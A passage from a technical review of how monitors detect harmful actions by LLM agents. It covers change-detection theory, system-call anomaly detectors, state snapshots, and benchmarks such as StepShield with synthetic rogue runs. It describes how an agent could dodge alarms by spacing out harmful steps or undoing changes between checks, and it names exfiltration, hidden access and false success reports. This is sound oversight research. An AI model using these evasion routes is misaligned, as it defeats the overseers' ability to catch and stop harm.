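Lorden's result requires a change that lasts, but in the database run from the first section, the agent uploads the customer table, changes one permission and stops. A single step can trigger an alarm at γ = 10,000 only if it carries 9.2 nats on its own, meaning it is 10,000 times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. An upload might well meet that threshold once the monitor has checked what is in the archive.

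An agent that wants to avoid detection can also choose when to misbehave. Lorden defined delay by the worst case, and Veeravalli and Banerjee report a later result that this equals the delay when an adversary who sees all of the monitor's observations picks the moment of onset. For CUSUM the worst moment is when the sum is zero, so timing alone can't push the average delay beyond what the theory allows for. An agent can cause a longer delay by spacing out its harmful steps. If harmful steps add +0.5 to the sum on average and harmless ones −0.5, putting three harmless steps between harmful ones makes the sum tend downwards, and the alarm can take hundreds of steps.

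The formula also assumes that the builder knows how both harmless and harmful steps are distributed. The builder can usually measure harmless behaviour. For unknown harmful behaviour, Lorden proposed finding the distribution that best fits the recent steps and testing for it, and proved that this adds no delay to a first approximation. But the proof covers families of distributions that differ in a single parameter, and agent misbehaviour doesn't fit such a family. The method also needs the whole past record, or at least a long window of it.

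The remaining assumption is independence, which agents plainly violate. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that prompts, tool outputs and user feedback all depend on what came before, so a monitor should look for a change in how each score behaves given the past. Veeravalli and Banerjee cite a proof by Lai that the delay formula still holds for dependent data if the conditional log-likelihood ratios settle to a steady average. That condition may be reasonable for a machine on a production line, but a coding agent that reads files for 30 steps, edits for 20 and then runs tests has no such average.

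Xie proposes monitoring a deployed system across many completed interactions. This removes the shortage of steps, because the sum can keep growing from one run to the next. The approach is suited to detecting a lasting change, such as a faulty model update, but not a single bad run.

Itkin compared the theory with real detectors on a related problem, detecting where a language model starts to make things up. The test set had 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained at least one made-up passage. Itkin estimated that each token (a word or part of a word) carried 3.5 nats, so if one false alarm is allowed per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the places where a made-up passage began, with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens. When Itkin counted the misses too, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. That is a poor result given how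 many false alarms were allowed. Texts averaged about 120 tokens, so the limit allows roughly one false alarm in every clean text.

Part of the problem is that invented passages averaged only about 11 tokens, so a typical one ended before a detector had enough evidence. The 1.3-token minimum is also doubtful, because Itkin calculated it by treating the 33 measured features as independent and normally distributed. A CUSUM detector built on the same assumption took 41 tokens, which Itkin attributes to the assumption's poor fit.

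Itkin's breakdown of the speed gain matters more for agent monitors. A simple detector that scored each token separately took 31 tokens, and a better one, also without memory, took 18. Itkin attributes only about a quarter of the total improvement to accumulating evidence over the sequence. Tokens aren't actions, but a sequence-level monitor's advantage may likewise come only partly from its memory.

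### Early evidence from system calls

Computer security researchers were detecting attacks from short sequences of system calls in the 1990s. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built an anomaly detector for Unix programs, chiefly the mail program sendmail. They slid a short window along normal traces of a program's system calls and built a profile of which calls followed which, and at what distance. In their worked example, the normal trace is open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close, and the window looks three calls ahead. If a new trace has "open" in place of the second "mmap", four of its 18 pairs of calls are missing from the profile, even though every call in it also appears in the normal trace.

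Forrest and colleagues built sendmail's profile from 112 artificial messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, the profile had about 1,500 entries, and in a typical run almost no new patterns appeared after 3,000 calls. They also traced four kinds of successful attack, three on sendmail and one on a printing program. Between 0.3% and 4.2% of the pairs in those traces were missing from the attacked program's profile.

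The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because Forrest and colleagues added every mismatch from normal mail to the profile, so normal mail could not produce any, and they set no alarm threshold. One result suggests that a threshold would have been hard to set. A forwarding loop, in which two misconfigured accounts bounce mail back and forth, produced 1.8% mismatches, six times the rate of the least visible attack. The method also ignored the arguments of each call, such as which file a program opened. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss intruders who used someone else's account and attacks that grab a file before a program has restricted access to it, because the program behaves normally in both cases.

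In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) switched to exact sequences of ten system calls (sendmail's profile held 1,318) and traced programs in everyday use to look for false positives. They distinguished normal behaviour from legal behaviour. A program that runs out of disk space may execute error-handling code that is legal but almost never runs, and they wanted the detector to flag it. They also thought it was probably impossible to collect every normal variation, so some alarms will come from harmless behaviour missing from the profile.

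### How long the window must be

These methods traditionally fix the window's length in advance, as *Modeling System Calls for IDS* notes, and for some years nobody could explain why the window seemed to need at least six calls. Tan and Maxion (2002) explained in *Why 6?* that an attack may contain a sequence that never occurs in normal data, although all of its shorter parts do. A detector that checks for exact matches can't detect such a sequence unless its window is at least as long as the sequence. In the accounting example, "read A's records, compress" and "compress, upload to B" are both normal, so the detector needs a window of three to flag the full sequence.

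Tan and Maxion tested this with artificial data. They inserted never-seen sequences of two to nine symbols into a normal stream and tried window lengths from two to 15. The exact-match detector found a sequence if and only if the window was at least as long as the sequence. The window length of six came from a single attack trace in the original data, whose shortest never-seen sequence had six calls. Another team had found that a window of two worked just as well on other data.

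Tan and Maxion also tested a detector that estimates how probable each symbol is given the ones before it. It found all the inserted sequences even with short windows, but Tan and Maxion had assembled those sequences from rare fragments, which a probability-based detector can flag. It would not have this advantage in the accounting example, where every fragment is common.

A very long window can catch patterns that a short one misses, but it needs far more normal data to avoid raising false alarms. An agent with 20 types of action can produce 400 different pairs, 8,000 triples and 64 million sequences of six actions. As the window grows, more and more harmless sequences are missing from the normal data, and an anomaly detector that flags unseen sequences will flag them all.

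Sparse data can also mislead a builder choosing the sequence length. Lee and Xiang proposed a measure of how uncertain the next call is given the preceding ones. In the sendmail data, that uncertainty fell to almost nothing at sequences of six or seven calls, which seemed to explain the magic number. Tan and Maxion ran the same calculation on random symbols, where the next one is unpredictable, and saw the same drop at six. The likely explanation is that nearly every long sequence in a limited sample occurs only once, so whatever followed it appears to be the only possibility.

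Sendmail was easy to profile because it runs the same fixed code every day and its normal sequences soon repeat. An LLM agent composes a new series of actions for each task, so a profile of its exact sequences would take much longer to complete, if it could be completed at all. An LLM monitor partly avoids this problem because it can judge an unfamiliar sequence by what the actions mean, but it still needs to see the relevant steps. If an agent reads the customer table at step 10 and uploads it at step 210, a monitor that reads the last 50 steps misses the earlier read, just as a monitor that reads only the upload would.

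## Theory: why detecting abnormal states is costly in complex environments

A state-based monitor can detect lasting damage, such as the changed permission in the database run, without observing the step that caused it. It can also detect effects missing from the agent's record. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) warns that a tool may return only "success" without reporting side effects, in which case the monitor has to read the state to detect what changed.

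A company's environment may hold millions of files and records, most of them irrelevant to any particular harm. The amount of work monitoring takes depends on how much of this data the monitor examines and what it compares the data with.

### Three ways to check a state

A specification check tests only the facts named in its rule. For the rule "only administrators may edit the customer table", one query can list the accounts with edit permission and report any that don't belong to an administrator. Nothing else in the company affects the answer, so false alarms don't multiply as the environment grows. The rule can still be out of date. If a manager lets a contractor edit the table for a week and nobody updates the rule, the check raises a false alarm every time it runs that week. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) found that rule writers keep revising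 fixed security rules, partly to reduce false positives. The bigger limitation is that the check misses any harm nobody wrote a rule for.

A snapshot comparison records the environment before and after a run and lists every difference. This method doesn't require anyone to foresee the harm, but someone must still decide which differences the task allows. After a tidying task, the list might contain one unwanted permission change alongside 40,000 deletions of duplicates that the user wanted removed.

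Comparing snapshots also misses changes to anything the snapshots leave out. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes a coding task that depended on a database stored outside the project's code. Agents that resumed the half-finished task from a saved list of code changes failed all five attempts, while agents that resumed from a full snapshot succeeded in four of five. A monitor that compared only the code would have missed any damage to that database.

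To fit an anomaly detector, the builder collects many normal snapshots and turns each into a list of numbers, called features, such as the size of the customer table or the number of accounts that can edit it. A standard way to score a new snapshot x is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average of the normal snapshots and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With one feature, D is simply the number of standard deviations from the average.

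The distance becomes more useful when features are related. Suppose the sizes of the customer table and its nightly backup have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1, which is unremarkable. If the table is two standard deviations above average and the backup is two below, D is about 8.9. Neither size is very unusual by itself, but the combination suggests that the backup no longer covers the whole table.

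### What each extra feature costs

Watching more features makes it harder to notice a change in any one of them. Suppose a monitor watches d independent, normally distributed features, with a separate threshold for each, and the operator wants only 5% of harmless snapshots to raise an alarm. Each feature can then have a false alarm rate of only

1 − 0.95^(1/d),

which is about 0.5% for 10 features and 0.03% for 200. Now suppose that the agent does something harmful that shifts one feature by three standard deviations.

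| Features | Threshold for each, in standard deviations | Chance that the shifted feature crosses it | Chance of an alarm using Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 2.80 | 58% | 49% |
| 200 | 3.66 | 26% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 4.41 | 8% | 6% |

The harm is the same size in every row. The Mahalanobis distance does worse here because it adds up the deviations of all the features. With 200 independent features, D² averages 200 in harmless snapshots and has a standard deviation of 20, so the 9 points the harm adds are hard to detect. With 5,000 features, the detector flags harmful snapshots barely more often than harmless ones. The Mahalanobis distance does better when the harm moves many features slightly or breaks a usual relationship between them, as in the backup example.

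Monitors can still detect large changes despite this penalty. With 5,000 features, a shift of six standard deviations would cross its threshold 94% of the time, and deleting the whole customer table causes a far larger shift. Many real features also move together, so 5,000 of them may behave like a few hundred independent ones. The penalty matters most for small changes with serious consequences, such as one altered permission among thousands.

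Permissions also fit the normal distribution poorly. If a permission never changed while the builder was collecting data, its variance is zero and Σ has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every variance, but then the first change to that permission looks extreme, whether or not somebody authorised it.

The builder also has to estimate Σ from data. It has 1,830 distinct entries for 60 features and 20,100 for 200. With 60 snapshots or fewer, the estimated matrix for 60 features can't be inverted. With 100 independent snapshots it can, but the textbook threshold for a 5% false positive rate would flag about 99% of new harmless snapshots, because the estimate fits chance patterns in the sample. Even with 1,000 snapshots, the rate would be about 11%. Setting the threshold on separate harmless data corrects the false positive rate, but raises the threshold and so lowers recall.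 Collecting enough data is also slow, because a server usually changes little from one hour to the next, so hourly snapshots are far from independent.

A threshold set on separate data can still be unreliable if there is too little of that data. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited intrusion detectors that analyse how processes, files and network connections interact. One common rule raises an alert whenever a score exceeds the highest score in a harmless validation set. If that set has N scores and new harmless scores come from the same distribution, the false positive rate is 1/(N + 1), so it depends on how much data the builder set aside. When Moon and colleagues used only a sample of one detector's validation day, without retraining the detector or changing its test scores, its median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

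### Why harmless environments keep changing

The calculations so far assume that normal behaviour stays the same, but it rarely does. Ordinary commands write to logs, fill caches and create temporary files. A builder can exclude these files from the comparison, but an attacker may tamper with them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its system with a malicious script that deletes an audit log.

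Other people and programs besides the agent use the environment. During a 20-minute agent run, sales staff may edit the customer table while a scheduled job replaces yesterday's backup. Two snapshots show that a customer's address changed, but not who changed it. To find out, the monitor needs a log of who wrote what, so it no longer relies on state alone.

Workloads change as well. A profile fitted to a quiet week may not suit the end of the financial year or the day after a software update. Some legitimate tasks are also new to an anomaly detector. For example, a company may ask an agent to move its whole database to a new provider, which it does once a decade. The resulting state will look nothing like the normal snapshots, so the detector will flag it, and more data on ordinary days wouldn't prevent this.

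Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the best-known version of this argument in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), about anomaly detection in computer networks. They wanted to explain why network operators used so few of the many anomaly detectors that researchers had published. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful novelty. Errors also matter more in security. A wrong book recommendation does an online shop little harm, whereas a false security alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may be disastrous. Network traffic also varies so much, even within one organisation, that it can be hard to find a stable definition of "normal".

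Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what an operator needs to know. The detector reports that something is unusual, but the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack. They advised choosing a narrow target and understanding why a particular method should detect it, rather than abandoning machine learning. The paper won a Test of Time award from the IEEE security conference in 2020, according to Corelight (2020), a company that Sommer and Paxson helped found. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) still cites it to explain why machine learning struggles with intrusion detection.

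Later work mostly supports this theory. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five recent anomaly detectors on data from customers of a large technology company. These detectors read system logs rather than snapshots, but they also depend on a profile of normal activity. Using data from one computer whose activity changed daily, Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on one day and tested them on the following week, which contained no attacks. Three of the five had false positive rates above 23%.

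Xiao and colleagues traced the false alarms to three causes. Some came from activity that was rare in the training data, such as a Windows process running more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. Others came from new activity, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. The rest came from familiar activity with changed details, such as new file names or internet addresses. More training data might help with the rare activity, but new activity will always appear.

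One of the five detectors kept its false positive rate below 1%, but apparently by missing almost everything. In a real cryptocurrency-mining attack on another machine, it flagged 9 of 31,729 malicious items. The five detectors' average AUROC on that attack was 0.61, not far above guessing. The best detector reached 0.92 because it examined the text of commands, and the attackers had disguised theirs with an encoding that harmless programs on that machine rarely used. This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to look for a specific difference between attacks and normal activity.

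Anomaly detection should work better in environments that change little. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of security for industrial control systems, describes it as well suited to factory equipment because the devices behave fairly consistently. But even there, legitimate changes to production make false positives hard to control. Anomaly detection should work less well for an LLM agent that takes on a different task every hour, because its normal behavior varies much more.

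### A simulated phone and a live network

Comparing snapshots works best when the builder controls the whole environment. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated Android phone with 28 apps, including imitations of WeChat, Spotify and eBay. The simulator can save, as structured text, everything an agent can change. At the end of each run, it compares the final state with the starting state and reports any change the task's designer did not allow. If an agent was supposed to set an alarm but also sent a message, the message appears in the comparison.

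Wu and colleagues tested nine AI models on 256 tasks and found unexpected changes in 4.7% to 14.5% of runs, depending on the model. More capable models didn't reliably cause fewer unexpected changes. The second-best model at completing tasks had the lowest rate, and the third-best had the highest. Five models specialised in operating phone apps had rates from 7.6% to 14.1%. These figures measure how often agents have side effects, but not how precise an alarm triggered by unexpected changes would be, since such changes can be harmless.

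Several features of the simulator make this comparison possible. It keeps large, mostly unchanging content, such as posts and products, apart from the data an agent can alter, and it compares only the data the agent can alter. Advertisements, recommendations and incoming messages change only when the researchers want them to, and nobody else is using the phone. This removes almost all sources of harmless change, so the remaining problem is to list the acceptable results of each task. People tested every task from start to finish to check that its list covered the reasonable ways of completing it.

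Building the 28 apps that provide that control took about 60 person-days, or three to four for a typical everyday app. Adding tasks is faster. One developer using AI coding tools recently added 30 in about eight hours, although a fifth needed further revision after human review.

Wu and colleagues built a simulator because a real app's state is spread across private storage, caches and remote servers, which makes it hard for researchers to read, reset or copy. A company network has the same problem on a larger scale. It may include several databases, thousands of laptops, a payroll provider and cloud accounts that different teams control. No single command captures all of them at the same moment. By the time a monitor has copied the last system, the first has changed, so the copies might show a payment in the bank records but not in the company's accounts, even though nothing is wrong.

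A live network also has no list of permitted changes for each task. An operator could ask an LLM to judge which changes fit the user's request, but such judges also raise false alarms. Comparing the start and end of a run can also miss harm on the simulated phone. If an agent changes a privacy setting, uses the new setting and then changes it back, the comparison shows no change.

### Effects that appear late or not at all

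A monitor that reads the live environment can detect an effect only after it has happened. If the monitor checks at fixed intervals and harm is equally likely at any moment between two checks, it takes a further half interval, on average, to detect the harm. With hourly checks, that is 30 minutes, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds can take another 180 actions. The monitor may also miss short-lived changes entirely. If an agent grants a permission and removes it five minutes later, an hourly check has a 1 in 12 chance of detecting it.

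Checking more often reduces the delay, but false alarms add up over checks as they do over actions. If each check has a 1% false positive rate and errors are independent, hourly checks would produce at least one false alarm on 21% of days, and checks every five minutes would do so on 94%. Clustered errors would lower both figures. A file system can remove the wait between checks by reporting each write as it happens, but the monitor can still detect the change only after the file system has received it.

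Some effects take time to develop. An agent might create a scheduled job that deletes old backups on the first of each month. A monitor that lists scheduled jobs can find the job immediately, while a monitor that checks whether the backups exist will find nothing wrong for weeks. Attackers use such delays. In the cryptocurrency attack that Xiao and colleagues studied, the intruders altered the machine's job schedule so that their program would keep running.

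People can be slow to notice harm too. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 207 of which described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the reports that said whether the user had noticed, the user noticed immediately in 83%, noticed later in 10% and remained unaware in 8%. The unnoticed cases came from security researchers and typically involved the theft of passwords or keys. The actual share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people can't report harm that nobody has discovered.

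Deletion is a different problem because a list of today's files doesn't include a file that the agent deleted yesterday. The monitor needs either an earlier snapshot or a rule that names the file, but an early snapshot may already contain the harm. Xiao and colleagues describe an attacker who broke into a computer before anyone installed a detector, so the training data included the attack. Four of the five detectors did about as well as guessing or only slightly better. The fifth still reached an AUROC of 0.94, apparently because the malicious activity was rare enough to look unusual despite being in the training data.

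### Trying an action in a copy first

An agent can avoid much of this delay by working in a copy of the environment. A state-based monitor examines the copy, and the real environment changes only if the result is acceptable.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this for files. When the agent writes or deletes something, YoloFS stores the change separately and shows the agent a version of the files with the change applied. The original files don't change until the user reviews and accepts the edits. YoloFS can also show the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so seeing the state wasn't enough to recognise the problem. The user could still reject those changes.

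This approach doesn't help with secrets, because once an agent has read a password, the read can't be undone. YoloFS therefore asks the user before it lets a command read sensitive files. The approach also covers only files, so it wouldn't hold back an upload of the customer table for review.

Saving the state of a running system takes longer when it includes memory as well as files. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, report early results for a tool that saves files alone in 66 milliseconds, however many there are, and 1 GB of files and memory in 1.46 seconds. An existing tool takes 8.84 seconds to save the same 1 GB. For an agent that makes 300 calls and saves the state before each one, the total is 20 seconds for files alone, about seven minutes with memory, and 44 minutes with the existing tool.

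The copy also has to include everything the agent's programs depend on. Ang and colleagues give the example of a Python program connected to a database. If the system copies only the program, any experimental changes go to the real database. If the system copies only the database, the program may rely on outdated information about the database.

Ang and colleagues also tested five database systems on tasks that require many short-lived copies, and none completed the benchmark. One system finished 3% of a 1,000-step experiment because it limited the number of simultaneous copies. The benchmark simulates agents that explore hundreds or thousands of alternatives, which is much more demanding than making one copy before each risky action. Existing databases might be adequate for a monitor that makes copies only before a few kinds of command.

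Outside services are harder to copy. A company can't copy its bank's systems, and an email sent from a copied environment still reaches a real person. Ang and colleagues suggest replaying earlier responses or using a model to predict new ones. *Gecko* (2026) takes the second approach, with a simulator that predicts how each tool call would change the system's state. The monitor then checks a predicted state, so it will miss any side effect that the simulator doesn't model.

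### The running costs

Even without copying, each part of the environment needs its own instrumentation. Reading database permissions and reading cloud account settings require different programs, and either program may stop working after an update. The monitor also needs broad access, which makes it attractive to attackers.

The storage needed depends on how the system saves snapshots. Complete hourly copies of a 2 GB environment take up 48 GB a day. Saving only what changed takes much less space, but the system then has to detect the changes. Zhong and colleagues note that ordinary version control does this by scanning folders and processing the changed files, which gets slower as the folders grow. Monitoring is not the only reason to accept this overhead, because saved states also let an operator undo mistakes, which *Planarian* (2026) treats as a basic requirement for running agents safely.

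Anomaly detectors also need refitting whenever normal behaviour changes. Using one profile for many machines saves effort but can make detection less accurate. When Xiao and colleagues trained detectors on one Windows computer and tested them on another, the average AUROC fell by about 27%. The services they studied protected some 15,000 machines, so fitting a profile to each would take a lot of work. Profiles also transfer poorly between agent models, so a company may have to refit its detector when it changes its agent's model.

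Investigating alarms probably takes more resources than any other part of detection, and published precision can be a poor guide to how much investigation a detector will require. Moon and colleagues examined one detector with a reported precision of 94%. Only seven of its 994 alarms were on items that its own answer key marked as part of an attack. The reported figure also credited the detector with malicious items near an alarm, so it isn't the share of alarms that were correct, although an alarm close to an attack may still help an analyst.

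Grouping related alarms saves some of this work. On the machine with the cryptocurrency attack, the best detector Xiao and colleagues tested raised nearly 40,000 false alarms in one day. Many came from the same programs running repeatedly, so they involved only 321 distinct programs. At five minutes per program, an analyst would still need more than three working days to clear one day's false alarms from one machine.

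## Experiments that mark the step where harm begins

Someone has to mark the step where harm begins in every harmful run to measure a monitor's delay or to tell a well-timed alarm from a premature one.

In the revised version of StepShield, their benchmark for coding agents, Felicia and colleagues label the first harmful step of each harmful, or "rogue", run. The benchmark has 9,429 runs in total.

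### Runs with a known onset

Felicia and colleagues started from 127 patterns of misbehaviour. Some came from agents they had monitored at work, such as one that silently copied access keys to an outside address during a data migration. Others came from public catalogues of attack techniques, software vulnerabilities and AI incidents. Each pattern combines a legitimate task with a violation. The violations cover stealing data, gaining extra permissions, hijacking computing resources, planting malicious code in software that others install, destroying data, and leaving hidden access for later.

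Real logs are confidential and real incidents are rare, so language models (GPT-4o and Claude 3) wrote the runs as text. For each pattern, a model wrote a clean run that completed the task and a rogue run that departed from the task at a step named in the prompt. Runs have 3 to 20 steps, about 13 on average, and the departure can begin at any step except the first and the last. A separate LLM judged whether and where each run went wrong, and human reviewers examined the cases where its answer differed from the label set by the prompt.

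The main test used 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, based on patterns not used to develop the monitors. Each monitor classified every step before execution, using only the steps so far. A single flagged step counted as an alarm for the run.

The benchmark has two main measures of timing. Let s be the onset and d the step of the first alarm. The early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which

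s ≤ d ≤ s + 3,

so the alarm comes at the onset or up to three steps later. The intervention gap is the average of d − s over all detected rogue runs, which is simply the average detection delay. Both measures leave out missed runs, but multiplying the early intervention rate by recall gives the share of all rogue runs caught in time.

### Results for the four monitors

One monitor is a filter that checks each step against 847 text patterns. It flagged 86% of the rogue runs but also 78% of the clean ones. In rogue runs, its alarms came five steps before the onset on average. The onset falls at about step 7 in a run of average length, so a typical alarm came at around step 2. Of the filter's detections, 23% fell within the three-step window, close to the 24% expected from random timing, so it caught roughly 20% of all rogue runs in time.

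The second monitor is an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which reads the proposed step and the five before it. It flagged 95% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones, and 89% of its detections fell within the window. It therefore caught 92 of the 108 rogue runs (85%) in time.

A constraint checker, which applies hand-written rules with thresholds tuned on training runs, had the worst timing. Its early intervention rate was 8%, significantly below random. The reported significance test is consistent with about 26 detections, two of them within the window, which would put its recall near 24%.

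The last monitor is a cascade of the filter and the judge. The filter gives each step a confidence score between 0 and 1. The cascade raises an alarm at 0.80 or above, lets the step through at 0.40 or below, and sends only the steps that score in between to the judge. The filter settles 74% of steps this way, which cuts the cost of judging 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.08. But the judge can't correct the filter's confident mistakes, so a harmless step scored 0.80 or above still raises an alarm, and a harmful step scored 0.40 or below still goes ahead. In Anthropic's two-stage gate, by contrast, the slower check can overrule any alarm from the fast one.

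### Precision at realistic base rates

Felicia and colleagues calculated precision for a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger test set. The precision formula from the first section gives 60% for the judge and 9% for the filter. An alarm from the filter therefore barely raises the probability that a run is rogue, from 8.1% to 9%.

They describe 8.1% as conservative because agents fail more often than that in several published tests. But many of those tests were designed to provoke failures, and the rate of harm in ordinary use is probably far lower. If one run in a thousand is rogue, the judge's precision drops to 1.7%, or about 59 false alarms for each correct one, and the filter's precision drops to 0.1%.

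The judge's false positive rate is also uncertain, because it is estimated from six false alarms in 108 clean runs. The true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 12%. At the 8.1% base rate, precision would then be between about 40% and 80%.

The false positive rate would also be higher in longer runs. If errors are independent, a rate of 5.6% over 13 steps corresponds to about 36% over 100 steps.

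Other judge models made different trade-offs. OpenAI's o4-mini had a lower recall than GPT-4.1-mini, 88%, but raised fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging just one clean run in 108. Of its detections, 97% fell within the window, so it caught 92 rogue runs in time, the same number as GPT-4.1-mini. The extra recall of GPT-4.1-mini came entirely from alarms that were too early or too late to count. Without step labels, GPT-4.1-mini would have looked safer because of its higher recall. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

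### What the timing measure adds

Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors are unsuited to real-time oversight. They also describe the gap in timing between the filter and the judge as "completely invisible to accuracy, recall, or F1" (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall). That is true of recall, which is 86% for the filter and 95% for the judge, but not of the other two measures. On the held-out runs, the reported rates imply an accuracy of 54% for the filter and 95% for the judge, and F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.95. The filter's false positive rate was high enough to justify rejecting it without knowing when its alarms came.

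The step labels help explain the filter's high recall. More than three quarters of its alarms in rogue runs went off before anything had gone wrong. The filter fires on ordinary code, which is common in rogue runs.

Whether an early alarm should earn any credit depends on what happens next. If any alarm halts the agent for good, an alarm at step 2 prevents harm at step 7, though the monitor also stops clean runs for the same bad reason, which the false positive rate already counts. If a user can dismiss the alarm and let the agent continue, what matters is whether the monitor would fire again at the onset of harm. The early intervention rate doesn't measure this, because it uses only the first alarm.

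The three-step window is also generous for a gate, because an alarm at s + 3 counts as early intervention even though three steps, including the first harmful one, have already gone ahead. Felicia and colleagues tried narrower and wider windows on a larger set of runs. The judge's early intervention rate fell from 59% with a three-step window to 34% with a one-step window. Its recall on that set was 62%, so it caught only about 21% of the rogue runs at the onset or one step later.

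The judge's rate also fell with run length, from 71% in runs of 3 to 8 steps to 47% in runs of 15 to 20. Part of this fall is mechanical, because a three-step window covers almost everything after the onset in a five-step run. Real agent runs of several hundred steps are far longer than those tested.

### How much the judge gains from history

The filter matches text in one step, while the judge interprets six steps together, so a comparison between them varies both the mechanism and the amount of history. In the first section's terms, the judge gives an action-level verdict on sequence-level evidence.

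Felicia and colleagues varied the history separately, again on the larger set:

| Steps the judge could read | Early intervention rate | Recall | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 52% | 58% | 510 ms |
| Three earlier steps | 56% | 60% | 620 ms |
| Five earlier steps | 59% | 62% | 710 ms |
| All earlier steps | 55% | 60% | 850 ms |

The filter's early intervention rate on the same runs was 26%, so even with no history the judge kept about four fifths of its lead over the filter. Most of the advantage apparently came from using a language model, and only a little from reading a sequence. This is to be expected, because the prompt asked for a violation at one particular step, so the harm usually shows in that step. History would matter much more in runs like the accounting example, where no single command looks wrong.

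The drop when the judge reads everything is less convincing, and is weak evidence that long histories hurt. Felicia and colleagues plausibly suggest that irrelevant early steps dilute the signal, but the difference is only a few points and changes direction between versions of their paper. In the first version, reading everything gave the best result of the four, at 60%.

### Two test sets with opposite rankings

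The larger set has 639 matched pairs of rogue and clean runs, based on the patterns that went into developing the monitors. The results there look very different:

| Monitor | Early intervention rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 26% | 18.6% |
| Constraint checker | 18% | 19.7% |
| Cascade | 41% | 25.8% |
| Step-by-step judge | 59% | 36.4% |

The judge still has the best timing, but it now raises about twice as many false alarms as the filter, whereas on the held-out runs it raised about a fourteenth as many. The cascade is between its two parts on both timing and false alarms. With these figures, the judge's precision at a base rate of 8.1% would be 13% rather than 60%.

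The first version of the paper headlined a gap of 2.3 times in early intervention, measured on the larger set. The revised version reports a gap of about four times, measured on the held-out runs. Felicia and colleagues argue that the held-out runs give the fair comparison, because the filter's patterns were developed on the same templates as the larger set. This made that set's clean runs artificially easy for the filter and artificially hard for the judge.

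The explanation fits the filter well, since it did badly as soon as it met unfamiliar code. It fits the judge less well, because nobody had fitted GPT-4.1-mini to either set, and it isn't obvious why old templates would make it less accurate. Hard clean runs also can't explain why the judge's recall was 62% on one set and 95% on the other, since recall depends only on rogue runs. The rogue steps in the held-out set may be more blatant. Until someone finds the cause, it is best to treat the judge's 5.6% false positive rate as one of two very different measurements.

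Both sets also call for caution because the model that wrote each rogue run knew from the start, from its instructions, that the run would turn rogue. Automated checks looked for violations before the onset, but they could miss subtler hints of the coming change in the tone or in the short justification attached to each step. A real agent that goes wrong by accident, or one that is hiding something, wouldn't leave such hints.

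The narrower claim about this filter still holds, because its timing was no better than random on new runs and was poor even on familiar ones. The claim about pattern-based monitors in general is too broad. A short list of approved upload addresses is also a pattern-based monitor, and it would behave nothing like 847 patterns that fire on ordinary code.

### Detecting a bad run and finding the bad step

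Another 2026 benchmark tests whether models can find the risky steps in an agent's run. The risks come from the agent's own mistakes, such as doing more than the user asked or reporting success after a tool returned an error, rather than from attacks. The main set has 400 risky and 136 safe synthetic runs, and a monitor reads each one from start to finish.

Strong models were fairly good at telling risky runs from safe ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 87.5% of the risky runs and 24% of the safe ones. The models were much worse at locating the risky steps. The strict F1 score counts an answer as correct only if it identifies a risky step and classifies the mistake as the right one of twelve types. The best model in the main comparison scored about 37 out of 100, while human reviewers scored 73.

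Much of that shortfall comes from naming the type of mistake. When only the position counted, the leading models scored about 59 and people about 90. The strict score is also a little unfair to the models, because some steps involve several mistakes and the models' instructions left out the annotators' fixed order for choosing the main one. The position scoring was lenient, though, since an answer up to three messages away from the labelled step still counted.

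The most useful result on detection delay comes from a test that cut off each risky run just after its first risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 40% of these shortened runs, less than half its rate on full runs. It also flagged fewer safe runs, 6.5% instead of 24%, so part of the drop came from flagging less overall. But the average of its success rates on risky and safe runs also fell, from 82% to 67%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged 85.5% of the full risky runs and 45% of the shortened ones.

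So a monitor that waits for the end of a run can catch about twice as many of these mistakes as one that must decide at the onset. Later steps may contain further mistakes or show the consequences of the first. Sequential detection theory predicts this trade-off between evidence and delay. These results are more pessimistic than StepShield's, but the two benchmarks cover different kinds of failure. Opening a hidden account on a server is easier to recognise as it happens than skipping a required check.

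### Training a model to locate errors

If a monitor can identify the faulty step, the operator can return the agent to the state just before the error and let it try again instead of restarting the task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for this purpose in *TrajAD*.

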